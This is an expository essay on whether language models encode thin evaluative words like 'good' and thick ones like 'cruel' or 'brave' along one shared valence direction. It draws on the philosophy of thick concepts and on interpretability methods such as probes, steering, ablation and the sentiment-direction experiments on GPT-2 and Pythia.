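# Whether one shared valence direction runs through evaluative words in language model representations

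## Thick and thin words, and what a direction in a language model is

Calling an act *good* or *wrong* evaluates it but gives almost no information about what happened, while calling it *cruel*, *generous* or *brave* both evaluates and describes it. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, turn words into long lists of numbers. Researchers report a line through these numbers, with positive text towards one end and negative text towards the other. The question is whether *cruel*, *generous* and *brave* get their evaluative force from the same line as *good* and *wrong*, or whether each has an evaluative component of its own. Answering it requires some philosophy about what such words mean and some geometry about what it is for a model to represent something along a line.

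### Thin and thick terms

Thin terms such as *good*, *bad*, *right* and *wrong* evaluate but describe little, while thick terms both evaluate and describe. The English philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label "thick" in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) for concepts such as treachery, brutality and courage, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*. R. M. Hare had already distinguished "primarily" from "secondarily" evaluative words in 1952.

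Pekka Väyrynen's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the descriptive part of a thick word through the conditions an act must meet for the word to apply. A selfish act is bad in some way, but a bad act is selfish only if the agent puts herself ahead of others. Generosity requires giving to others out of one's own resources, so a judge who rules correctly has done something good without being generous. Courage requires some risk to the agent, so a donation made in perfect safety cannot be brave, though it may be generous.

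Williams described thick concepts as both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". If a thick word applies, that often gives someone a reason to act, and whether it applies depends on how things are. Thin concepts were supposed to be only action-guiding, which is contentious because a moral realist thinks the facts also settle whether an act is wrong. Some words are also hard to classify. It is unclear whether *honest* is partly evaluative or purely descriptive, and *good* in "a good knife" seems to take some descriptive content from *knife*. The core examples are clear enough to work with. Philosophers disagree about separability, the claim that a thick term's meaning divides into a descriptive part and a thin evaluative part.

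### From a word to a point in space

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as making two additions. An attention block gathers information from the current and earlier tokens and adds the result to the current token's list. A feedforward block then computes something from that one list alone and adds its result as well:

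new list = old list + attention output + feedforward output

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a probability for each possible next token. Engineers call the running list the residual stream. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes it as a shared channel that each component reads from and writes to.

An activation is the list of numbers a model produces at one layer for one piece of text. The list has hundreds of entries in the smallest models and many thousands in large ones, and we can treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions.

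A model has no single activation for *cruel*, because the activation depends on the layer and the sentence. Word order also matters, since attention in models of this type reaches only backwards. The activation at *cruel* can therefore contain information about the winter in "the winter was cruel" but not in "a cruel winter". Researchers have to choose where to read activations. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) records the activation at an adjective. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) averages over all the tokens of a short passage, which suits a study of mood but would mix a single word's activation with those of its neighbours.

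### Properties as directions

Most of this research assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models encode properties as directions in activation space. The classic illustration comes from an older kind of word vector. Take the vector for *Madrid*, subtract the one for *Spain*, add the difference to *France*, and the result lands close to *Paris*. The difference behaves like a capital-of direction. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers a compact formal version, in which each concept has its own vector and an activation h is their sum:

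h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

On this picture, the activation at *cruel* might contain a vector for causing suffering, others for grammar and register, and a component that makes the word negative. The question about thick terms is whether that negative component is the same vector that appears at *wrong*.

Two quantities do most of the work. The projection of an activation h onto a direction v measures how far h lies along v:

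projection = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Here h · v means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine compares two directions u and v regardless of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within a couple of hundredths of zero, so even a value of 0.3 is far above what chance alone would give. But the activations of unrelated words can have a high cosine just because they share a large common offset, so researchers often subtract the average activation first.

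Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims. One concerns displacements, such as moving from Spain to Madrid. Another is only that a weighted sum of a representation's entries can recover the property. A linearly represented property can also have more than one dimension. For example, models can arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, and evaluation may not fit on a single line either.

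### Three ways to find a direction

A valence direction has positive content at one end and negative content at the other, and researchers estimate it from examples. Tigges and colleagues describe several methods for doing this with the same data. They fill the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with positive words such as *incredible* and *enjoyed* or negative words such as *horrible* and *hated*, and collect the activations at the adjectives.

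The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

v = m₊ − m₋

where m₊ = (a₁ + … + aₖ)/k over the k positive activations, and m₋ is the same average over the negative ones. Suppose activations had only two entries, with m₊ = (4, 5) and m₋ = (1, 1). Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5. A new activation (2, 1) has projection (2×3 + 1×4)/5 = 2. The two averages project to 6.4 and 1.4, so the new text sits near the negative end.

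This method doesn't separate evaluation from other differences between the two sets. If every positive example concerns generosity and every negative one cruelty, v will contain giving and hurting along with good and bad. This is the central difficulty for thick terms, because they combine description with evaluation. Varying the examples helps. Berg and Kaiser pool passages on four pleasant states (contentment, absorption in a task, relief, serenity) and four unpleasant ones (distress, frustration, weariness, dread), with 56 passages for each state, so that features peculiar to any one state count for less in the average.

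A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to activations. For a positive-or-negative label, Tigges and colleagues use logistic regression, which finds a list of weights w such that

probability of "positive" = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·a))

comes out high for positive activations a and low for negative ones. The weights, scaled to length 1, define the direction. For graded ratings an ordinary linear regression does the same job. The usual test is accuracy on examples that played no part in the fitting, and it matters a great deal with word lists. A few hundred words in a space of several thousand dimensions are so sparse that some set of weights will almost always separate them under any labelling whatever, sensible or not. A probe can also succeed by memorising which word is which. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes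 the standard check, a control task in which researchers assign random labels to the words and see how well the probe does on those.

Probe weights and a difference in means are different kinds of object, even though a computer stores them in the same format. The difference in means is a displacement from typical negative text to typical positive text, while probe weights are a rule for computing a score. Yao and colleagues show that the two transform differently when the coordinates of the space change, so a cosine between them is meaningful only after someone has chosen how to define angles. A low cosine between one study's probe and another's difference in means could therefore reflect the methods as much as the model.

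The third recipe uses no labels. It takes the first principal component of a set of activations, which is the direction along which they vary most. This is the direction v of length 1 that maximises the average of (v · (a − m))², where m is the overall mean. Its sign is arbitrary, and it represents valence only if valence is the largest source of variation in the material. Researchers can arrange this by choosing the material carefully. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, give a model 175 statements on contested topics, roughly balanced between ones it supports and ones it opposes, and call the first principal component of the activations the "Judgment Axis". With less careful selection, the first component might track sentence length or topic. Principal components can also be used to remove unrelated variation from a direction.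 Berg and Kaiser compute the first ten from 96 neutral passages and remove them from their difference in means, reasoning that whatever varies strongly in neutral text is unlikely to be valence.

### Steering, ablation and what a model uses

All three recipes give directions that correlate with a property, but the model may not use those directions. If most of the wrongdoing in a set of stories is violent, a probe for *wrong* could score well by tracking violence, even if the model judges wrongness some other way. Ferrando and colleagues point out that a probe's high accuracy is no evidence that the model relies on the information for its predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds that inspecting the probe's weights will not settle whether it does, because the internal features that align with a probe need not be the ones that drive behaviour. Showing that the model uses a direction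 therefore requires intervening on it and measuring the change in behaviour.

Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, and watching how the output changes:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction. With v̂ for v scaled to length 1,

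h′ = h − (h · v̂) v̂

In the two-entry example, v̂ is (0.6, 0.8), and ablation turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), whose projection onto v is zero. Steering tests whether adding more of the direction is enough to change the model's behaviour, and ablation tests whether removing the direction impairs that behaviour.

Both tests have confounds. Pushing activations far enough in any direction takes them outside the range that ordinary text produces, and the output may change for that reason alone. Berg and Kaiser guard against this by capping the strength at a level where the model still writes coherently, and by comparing their direction with random ones of the same length. Ablation removes everything along the direction, including any descriptive content that the method for finding it let in. So if ablating a "good versus bad" direction made a model worse at recognising cruelty, we still wouldn't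 know whether the model had lost the information that cruelty is bad or some of the information that it involves suffering.

### Three things that go by the name of valence

Valence is how positive or negative something is represented as being, but studies use the word, and the related term "sentiment", for quite different things. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, finds that researchers use "sentiment" for emotion, opinion, expected market movements and an undefined good–bad dimension, and calls it a confounded measure. For thick terms, we need to distinguish three senses of valence.

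One is the evaluative meaning of a word. *Generous* normally conveys approval and *cruel* disapproval. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen (2023) point out in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora* that this is narrower than having pleasant or unpleasant associations. *Sunny* has happy associations, but calling a room sunny does not in itself express approval. In one widely available sentiment dictionary, which scores words from −1 to +1, *sunny* and *honest* both get +0.76, and *moldy* and *rude* both get −0.71. A direction that reproduced those scores perfectly would therefore not distinguish evaluation from association.

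The emotional tone of a text is also distinct from the valence of its evaluative words. "I am heartbroken that so generous a man has died" is a sad sentence, but it expresses admiration and contains a word of praise, "generous". "Nobody could call her cruel" defends someone, but it contains a word of condemnation, "cruel". An activation averaged over either sentence reflects both the evaluative word and the tone.

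The last is the model's own approval or preference, which can also differ from the evaluation a word normally conveys. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the laissez-faire capitalist who sees nothing bad in selfishness. This person knows that *selfish* is normally a criticism but does not share the judgement behind it. A model could likewise represent a word as a criticism while its answers favoured the act the word describes. Lu and colleagues start from the model's stance, deriving their axis from statements it supports or opposes. Berg and Kaiser go further in separating stance from wording. In one design, they hold every visible word fixed, steer the model only while it processes the text about one of two "zones" with meaningless names, and then ask which zone it chooses.

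### What published studies measure

Few studies compare thick and thin words directly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, look for representations of emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that sorts moral concerns into domains such as care and loyalty. *Value Entanglement* (2026) rates whole sentences for morality, grammaticality and the price of the goods they mention. The annotation guide for *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) does distinguish thick from thin morality, treating its moral domains as thick and giving "thin morality" its own label, but these labels are for human annotators to apply to online comments. Most work on activations has measured sentences, emotions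 or moral categories, so any conclusion about the words *cruel* and *wrong* requires a further inference.

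## Three possible answers and the geometry each predicts

Philosophers have long argued about whether the badness in *cruel* is the same as the badness in *wrong*. They disagree about whether the evaluation in a thick word can be separated from the description. They also disagree about whether every thick word contains the same evaluation, which bears more directly on how many directions we should expect to find in a model.

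### Whether description and evaluation come apart

The simplest version of separability, held by Charles Stevenson and R. M. Hare, treats a thick word as a description with an attitude attached. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* explains that, on this account, someone who calls an act cruel attributes certain purely descriptive qualities to it and disapproves of it because of them. Simon Blackburn thinks the attitude is less tightly tied to the word. Calling someone *frugal* is usually praise, but it is a criticism if the person's main job is dispensing hospitality, an example of Blackburn's given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He concludes that most supposedly thick words are descriptive in meaning and evaluative only in use.

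John McDowell raised the best-known objection in 1981. If *cruel* meant some description plus disapproval, a person who grasped only the description could work out which acts count as cruel, including new ones, without any idea why people object to them. McDowell thought nobody could do this. Margaret Little's examples, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance*, show how hard it is to say what cruel acts have in common without using the word *cruel*. Kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt and forgetting a person when sending out party invitations can all be cruel, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not being cruel. Bernard Williams agreed that people have to grasp a thick word's "evaluative point" to know where it applies. Jonathan Dancy, another inseparabilist, thinks even talk of "combining"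 evaluation and description is misleading, because it suggests two distinct elements.

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, grant that nobody can apply *cruel* or *brave* correctly without making evaluations, but they deny that this makes description and evaluation inseparable in these words. In one of their two patterns of analysis, the description limits what kind of thing the word can apply to, and evaluation determines which things of that kind it does apply to. A just distribution is one that is good because of some feature of its distributive shape, and the meaning of *just* leaves open which feature. An egalitarian thinks the feature is equality, someone else thinks it is a match between reward and merit, and both are using the same concept. An outsider who knew only that the word applies to distributions could not tell which ones are just. Dancy objects to such analyses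 that any descriptive meaning, however slight, could be the whole meaning of some word. Elstein and Hurka reply that the descriptive part of *just* does pick out a class, but that class is all distributions, not only the just ones.

Their other pattern puts a second evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is good, and the agent accepts harm in pursuit of goods that outweigh it. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because Greek civilisation was worth their deaths, but someone who dies resisting a robber's demand for a nickel is foolhardy. Telling these cases apart requires judging what is worth dying for. That judgment needs only the thin notions of good and evil, so courage still breaks down into description and thin evaluation. Cruelty has the same structure on this account, since it means causing some evil from a desire for it or with indifference to it.

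This answers McDowell's argument, at least in the form that Williams and Dancy repeat. Elstein and Hurka acknowledge that it is not a positive argument for separability. The dispute remains open.

They argue that the *good* in all these analyses is the same. If Greece was worth dying for, it was also worth refusing a bribe for, and the refusal would show integrity. If courage and integrity involved different kinds of goodness, this connection would be a coincidence. Allan Gibbard disagrees. He also separates a descriptive part from an evaluative one, but thinks the evaluative part is specific to each word. On his analysis, calling something *lewd* expresses "L-censoriousness", a special feeling of shock and censure, rather than general disapproval. So someone can think that description and evaluation are separable and still expect a different evaluation in each word.

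Inseparabilists disagree about this too. Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas compare the relation between *brutal* and *bad* to that between *red* and *coloured*. Everything red is coloured, but being red is not being coloured plus some extra ingredient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the analogy is imperfect, because nothing is both red and yellow all over, but an act can be both brutal and selfish. Dancy and Simon Kirchin hold instead that a thick concept is evaluative in its own right, even when it conveys nothing positive or negative. If models worked like that, a thick word might have no stable position on a line from bad to good.

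### One goodness or several

G. E. Moore thought that the intrinsic goodness of a good person and of a good dessert is the same quality, even if different features give rise to it. In *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), Georg Henrik von Wright denied that the forms of goodness are "species of a generic good". He distinguished instrumental goodness (a good knife serves its purpose well), technical goodness (a good chess player excels at an activity), medical goodness (a good heart is healthy), beneficial goodness (exercise is good for people because it promotes their welfare) and hedonic goodness (a good dinner is pleasant).

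Some of von Wright's forms of goodness differ in structure as well as in subject. The opposite of a good knife is a poor knife, and he treats poorness as the absence of goodness, so on his account there is no instrumental badness. The opposite of the beneficial is the harmful, which makes someone worse off. A model that represented these forms separately might have a line for tools that starts at zero and a line for welfare that runs from harm through zero to benefit. Von Wright does not list moral goodness as a separate form because he explains it through benefit and harm. His account would put *cruel* and *wrong* in one family and *delicious* and *well-made* in others.

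Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), starts from how people respond to things. She argues that goods differ in how we should value them as well as in how much, and that love, respect, honour and awe are distinct attitudes rather than different amounts of one. Either view suggests that a model could have several evaluative axes, each shared by a family of words.

### Three hypotheses about models

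Suppose we could isolate the difference that evaluation makes to a model's activation at a thick word, separately from everything else the word conveys. Call this the word's evaluative contrast, e_w, and point it from criticism towards praise. Let v be a direction of length 1 that comes from thin words, for instance the average of *good* minus *bad* and *right* minus *wrong*. Then

e_w = b_w v + r_w

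where b_w = e_w · v is the amount of the thin axis in the word's contrast, and r_w is whatever is left over, at right angles to v. Any vector at all can be split like this, so the equation assumes nothing about thick words. The hypotheses are about the sizes and contents of the two parts.

| Hypothesis | b_w | r_w | Cosine between two words' contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared axis | positive for every word | zero | 1 |
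| A separate component for each term | about zero | all of the evaluation | about 0 |
| A shared component plus specific ones | positive for every word | evaluative, and different for each word | between 0 and 1 |

If there is one shared axis, words can still differ in strength. *Cruel* may lie further from neutral than *rude*, which changes b_w but not the direction. If evaluation comes in families, the remainders of related words would point in similar directions, and the table of cosines would contain blocks. For example, cosines would be high among words for kindness and cruelty and among words for beauty and ugliness, but lower between the two groups.

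Elstein and Hurka's single concept of goodness best fits one shared axis, and Gibbard's word-specific attitudes fit separate components. Harcourt and Thomas are perhaps closest to the shared-plus-specific hypothesis, since they hold that brutality and selfishness are both ways of being bad. These matches are loose, and a linear split in a model would not by itself settle the philosophical dispute about meaning, because a model might represent a word in two parts even if the word's meaning can't be divided that way.

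*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) draws a similar three-way distinction for moral categories such as care and loyalty. In "collapse" the average cosine between the categories' directions approaches 1, in "isolation" it approaches 0, and in "integration" it lies in between and varies in a structured way. The measured average is 0.26, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. But those directions separate moral from neutral text, so the similarity could reflect moral relevance rather than praise or blame.

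Some of the philosophy also makes b_w harder to interpret. If Blackburn is right about *frugal*, its b_w should change sign between a sentence about a household budget and one about a host, and a single value for the word would be an average over the chosen sentences. Embedded evaluations cause a different problem. Elstein and Hurka mention an analysis of compassion as sorrow at another's evil. On that analysis, *compassionate* expresses praise but contains a negative evaluation, so its activation might lie closer to the negative end than if it expressed praise alone. Subtracting the activation for an opposite such as *callous* should help, since *callous* concerns the same suffering and much of the embedded negative evaluation would cancel.

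### What the remainder contains

In practice, researchers cannot observe e_w. They can compute something like the activation at *generous* minus the activation at *stingy*, but these words differ in description as well as evaluation, since one involves giving freely and the other holding back. Most of that descriptive difference will end up in r_w. We would therefore expect a large remainder whether *generous* had an evaluative component of its own or its evaluation lay entirely along v and the rest was about giving.

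A remainder counts as evaluative only if it still predicts evaluation on new words. *Charitable* and *miserly* would be a poor test for r_w, the remainder of *generous* minus *stingy*, because they differ in giving in the same way. *Thrifty* and *extravagant* are better, because a thrifty person is praised for holding back and an extravagant person is criticized for spending freely. *Extravagant* will project further towards the *generous* end if r_w is about giving, and *thrifty* will if r_w is evaluative. r_w could also contain some of each, in which case the result depends on the proportions, and a test would need many such words.

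An evaluative component specific to *generous* would fail a test on new words because it would not carry over to them. Detecting it would require new sentences that keep the description the same but change the evaluation of the generous act. The hypothesis that every term has a fully separate component is therefore the hardest to confirm, and a failed test on new words is weaker evidence against it than it may seem.

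Sentiment dictionaries mix approval with pleasant associations, as Reuter and colleagues point out, so a remainder that predicted dictionary scores for new words might not be evaluative. Human judgements of whether a word praises or criticises would be better labels.

### The arithmetic of a partly shared direction

As a hypothetical example of a shared component, suppose six contrasts are each scaled to length 1 and have a cosine of 0.5 with v, and their remainders are unrelated (at right angles to one another). Then b_w is 0.5 for every word, and the thin axis accounts for 0.5² = 25% of each contrast's squared length. The remainder accounts for the other 75%.

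For two words i and j, the pairwise cosine is

e_i · e_j = (0.5v + r_i) · (0.5v + r_j) = 0.25 + r_i · r_j = 0.25

The cross terms vanish because the remainders are at right angles to v, and the last term vanishes because the remainders are at right angles to each other. Two words that each have a cosine of 0.5 with the thin axis v therefore have a cosine of only 0.25 with each other. Someone who looked only at the pairwise cosines could easily underestimate how closely each word aligns with v.

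The first principal component gives a larger number. Here it means the direction that captures the most squared length when nobody has subtracted an average first. For k contrasts of length 1 that all have the same positive cosine c with each other, this is the direction of their average, and the share it captures is

[1 + (k − 1)c] / k

To see why, take the dot product of any one contrast with the average of all k. The contrast's dot product is 1 with itself and c with each of the others, so its dot product with the average is [1 + (k − 1)c]/k. The squared length of the average is the same number. Dividing the dot product by the average's length and squaring the result therefore gives that number again, which is the share. With k = 6 and c = 0.25, the share is 2.25/6 = 37.5%. With six unrelated directions, c = 0 and the share is 1/6, or 16.7%.

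The component captures 37.5% although v accounts for only 25%, because the average of the six contrasts also includes a sixth of each remainder, so each word is partly compared with itself. The average has a cosine of about 0.82 with v. With 60 words instead of six and the same cosines, the component would capture about 26%. Comparisons of such percentages across studies therefore have to account for the number of concepts.

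Centring matters even more, because many standard programs subtract the average before they compute principal components, and here the average contains the whole of the shared component. After the subtraction, the first component captures 20% of the variance both in the worked example and for six unrelated directions, so the two cases look identical. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that one cannot distinguish integration from isolation by counting the dimensions of six centred moral directions.

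Even without centring, different arrangements can produce the same figures. Suppose the six words fall into two families of three, with cosines of 0.625 within each family and zero between families. No component is common to all six words, but the average pairwise cosine is still 0.25, because six of the fifteen pairs have a cosine of 0.625 and nine have zero. The first component also still captures 37.5%. The second component distinguishes the two arrangements, because it captures 37.5% here and 12.5% in the original example. The families would also be visible in the full table of cosines, but not in its average.

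Estimation error can also produce this pattern. All six words could have exactly the same evaluative direction, but with few examples, each estimate might have a cosine of only 0.5 with it. If the errors were unrelated, the pairwise cosines would again be 0.25. Refitting each direction on resampled examples, as Reblitz-Richardson does, gives some idea of how large this error is.

The arithmetic also doesn't show what the remainders contain. Pairwise cosines of 0.25 are compatible with one shared axis for evaluation if the remainders consist of descriptive content, such as giving, danger and suffering. If the remainders pass the test on new words, the same cosines support a shared evaluative component plus specific ones. Low cosines are therefore weak evidence for separate evaluative components unless researchers have first accounted for descriptive content.

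### Correlated projections on perpendicular directions

A common way to compare two evaluative directions is to project the same texts onto both and see whether the scores correlate. This can give a perfect correlation for directions that have nothing in common. Suppose a model has one direction for moral goodness and another, at right angles to it, for pleasantness. Four texts have these projections:

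| Text | Moral goodness | Pleasantness |
|---|---|---|
| An assault | −2 | −2 |
| A snub | −1 | −1 |
| A favour | 1 | 1 |
| A rescue | 2 | 2 |

The columns have a correlation of 1 even though the directions have a cosine of 0, because the more moral events in these texts also happen to be the more pleasant ones. Adding a malicious prank that everyone enjoys, at (−2, 2), and a painful sacrifice, at (2, −2), lowers the correlation to 0.11 without changing the directions. Steering would also show that the directions are separate. Moving the favour three units along the moral direction takes it from (1, 1) to (4, 1) and leaves its pleasantness at 1, at least until later layers process the change.

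For directions u and w, the correlation between projections is

correlation = (u · Cw) / √[(u · Cu)(w · Cw)]

where C is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each pair of entries in the activations varies together across the texts. The correlation equals the cosine if the activations vary equally in every direction, with no entries varying together. Otherwise it depends on the texts as well as on the directions. Most cruel acts in ordinary writing are also wrong, so scores for cruelty and wrongness would correlate strongly whether the model used one axis for both or two perpendicular ones.

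## Experiments that find one direction for positive and negative text

Most of the evidence for a valence direction comes from work on sentiment, usually in film reviews, tweets and short invented stories. Small language models have such a direction, and removing it makes them much worse at telling positive reviews from negative ones. It is less clear whether *cruel* and *brave* lie along it, because researchers found it using mostly thin words, which express approval or disapproval but describe little else.

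### From one neuron to a direction

In 2017, Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever reported a "sentiment neuron" in a network they had trained to generate reviews. The value of this one unit tracked whether the text was positive or negative. A single neuron is a direction that runs along a single entry of the activation. The network was an LSTM, an older design than today's language models. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), later analysis suggested that many neurons share the emotional content. The sentiment directions that Tigges and colleagues found in newer models also draw on many entries.

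Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, looked for a direction in text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that some models output to represent a whole text. They used pairs of short scenarios that people had ranked by pleasantness, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts the gums. They put each pair into a prompt in both orders, subtracted one embedding from the other, and took the first principal component of these differences. They used labels only to decide which end of the component was the pleasant one. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the component ranked 73.7% of new pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, an older model, reached 74.6% after training on the whole labelled dataset.

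This component measures pleasantness, so a painful but generous act would presumably score low on it. Several of the prompts also asked explicitly about pleasantness, which would tend to make it the largest source of variation. One component was not always enough for the best accuracy, which levelled off only at 10 to 50 components.

In *Representation Engineering*, also from 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues applied a similar approach to many concepts, including utility and morality. Earlier work had identified a moral direction in BERT. Finding a direction for each concept doesn't show whether the directions share a component.

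### Five ways to fit a direction to film reviews

Tigges and colleagues tested most thoroughly whether models use the direction. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of open models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, small by current standards. They fitted the direction to adjectives in their film-review template and then tested it on other text.

Three of their five methods were the difference in means, logistic regression and the first principal component. The fourth, k-means, sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels and takes the line between the cluster centres as the direction. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), chooses a direction by its effect on the output. It takes film reviews with opposite sentiment, swaps their projections onto a candidate direction, and adjusts the direction until the swap changes the model's assessment of the film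 as much as possible.

In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the five directions had cosines between 0.73 and 0.99 with one another, while their cosines with a random direction never exceeded 0.024. The difference in means and the logistic regression weights had a cosine of 0.99, so the distinction that Yao and colleagues draw between displacements and scoring rules hardly matters here. The agreement between methods makes it unlikely that the direction is an artefact of one of them. But all five used the same adjectives, so a different set of words might give a different direction.

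Tigges and colleagues tested the direction on ordinary writing by projecting words from a large sample of web pages onto it and asking GPT-4 to label them as positive, neutral or negative. Most words at one end were positive, most at the other were negative, and neutral words filled a wide range between them. Among the most extreme 0.1% at each end, the direction's classification matched GPT-4's labels for 78% to 89% of words, depending on the method. The labels had only a cursory human check, and they may reflect emotional tone more than evaluation. When Burnham asked GPT-4 Turbo and two other models to classify texts by "sentiment", their answers agreed much more closely with their own labels for emotional valence than with their labels for opinion.

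### Swapping and removing the projection

All of this is correlational. To test whether the model uses the direction, Tigges and colleagues used directional patching, which changes an activation's projection and leaves everything else alone. They ran the model on one text, h being its activation at some layer, and replaced its projection onto a direction d of length 1 with the projection from a text of opposite sentiment:

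h′ = h − (h · d) d + (h_other · d) d

If the model's answer flips, the projection was enough to determine it. The experiment tested Pythia-1.4B on template reviews with new adjectives and on 460 pairs from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from real film reviews. The treebank pairs included only phrases that the model already classified correctly.

| Method for finding the direction | Template reviews flipped | Treebank pairs flipped |
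|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 53.5% |
| Difference in means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| K-means | 72.7% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 72.7% | 12.3% |
| Random direction | 0% | 0.6% |

Each figure is from the layer that gave the best result. DAS achieved the 53.5% for real reviews, and the simpler methods achieved less than a third of that. DAS has an advantage because it is fitted to maximise this kind of effect, and Tigges and colleagues warn that it could overfit or push activations outside their normal range. It was not fitted on the treebank, though, so the result does carry over to new text. Directions with moderately high cosine similarity, which look like noisy versions of one another, can still differ threefold in their effect on the output.

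Letting DAS use two or three dimensions made almost no difference on the template reviews, and on the treebank it lowered the share of pairs flipped, to 49.0% and 39.4% respectively. So DAS found no useful second dimension in the templates. But the templates are very simple texts, such as "I thought this movie was horrible, I hated it", and would not reveal a second dimension that matters only in richer writing.

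Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer of Pythia-2.8B reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 62% on treebank sentences it had previously got right. Since guessing gives 50%, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy (38 of 50 points). Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%.

In a model of that size and date, one direction accounted for most of the ability to classify film reviews. Tigges and colleagues ask whether this direction is universal or "merely the first principal component of directions used across different sentiment tasks", and they suspect that it could split into more specific sentiment features. Such a principal component could pass every test above even if the model represented different kinds of evaluation partly separately.

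### Negation, commas and names

A word's projection can change as the model processes the sentence around it. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", *fail* and *doubt* start on the negative side in GPT-2 small and become positive after a few layers. Across 27 such examples, between 78% and 100% of the negated words changed sign between the first layer and the tenth, depending on how Tigges and colleagues had fitted the direction. The projection is therefore closer to the word's usual valence in an early layer and to the valence of what the sentence conveys in a later one. A study of thick terms could find that *cruel* in "Nobody could call her cruel" is negative in an early layer and positive in a later one.

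The model also stores sentiment at tokens that have none of their own, such as commas. Tigges and colleagues used stories about two characters, one who loves parties and one who hates them, that ended with a question about how one of them felt about an invitation. They swapped information between versions with the preferences reversed, and measured how far this reduced the model's tendency to choose correctly between "excited" and "nervous". Swapping the words before the comma in phrases such as "John hates parties," reduced it by 38%, and swapping only the commas reduced it by 37%. Some attention heads then pass the information on to the character's name when it appears again near the end. When 22 irrelevant tokens followed each preference, swapping the full stop after it had a 15% larger effect than swapping the phrase itself.

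The same thing happens in real reviews. Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy on the treebank by 18 points, nearly half the drop from removing it everywhere. Replacing the whole activation at each comma with an average one lowered accuracy by 19 points. So almost everything the commas contributed to this task could have lain along the one direction.

If the model copies the evaluation in a thick term such as *cruel* to the next comma, but not most of the description, the comma would be a good place to measure the evaluation by itself. The experiments don't show whether this happens. In the film-review task, the model only had to say whether a film was good or bad, so the results would not reveal whether it had also copied descriptive content to the comma.

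### The words used to find the direction

The 55 training adjectives include *good*, *bad*, *great*, *terrible*, *excellent* and *awful*. *Incredible* and *horrible* have some descriptive content in other contexts, but in a film review they express little more than praise or condemnation. *Cruel*, *generous* and *brave* are in neither the training nor the test list.

Some of the training words describe a film as well as evaluate it. A *boring* film fails to hold people's attention, and a film can be bad without being boring. *Tragic*, *offensive* and *charming* also describe the film. Among the 30 held-out adjectives, *lazy* is the clearest thick term, since calling someone lazy criticises them for a lack of effort, and *helpful* is a reasonable candidate. But the template applies *lazy* to a film, which is a looser use of the word and criticises the work at least as much as anyone's character.

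Tigges and colleagues report how accurately K-means separated the held-out adjectives as a group. In GPT-2 small, it classified all of them correctly in the first ten layers tested, 92% in the next two, and 33% in the last. The scores are multiples of one twelfth, so the number of test items was probably small. They plot only a handful of individual words and give no separate score for *lazy* or *helpful*.

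The held-out list also counts *modern*, *crisp* and *vivid* as positive and *ancient*, *noisy* and *flat* as negative. But *modern* and *ancient* are descriptions, and an ancient film is not necessarily bad. If the direction sorts these words as the list does, it reflects associations as well as evaluation, which is the problem Reuter and colleagues raise about *sunny*. Its success with *lazy* could then be due to the words that often appear near *lazy*.

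If someone repeated the test with *cruel*, *generous* and *brave*, and the film-review direction classified all three correctly, that would be evidence against the hypothesis that each thick term has an entirely separate evaluative component. It would not show whether the terms share only one evaluative axis or also have specific evaluative components, because classification depends only on which side of a threshold a word falls, and both hypotheses predict that *cruel* falls on the negative side. They differ on whether the part of the word's representation outside the shared direction is also evaluative, which Tigges and colleagues had no reason to examine.

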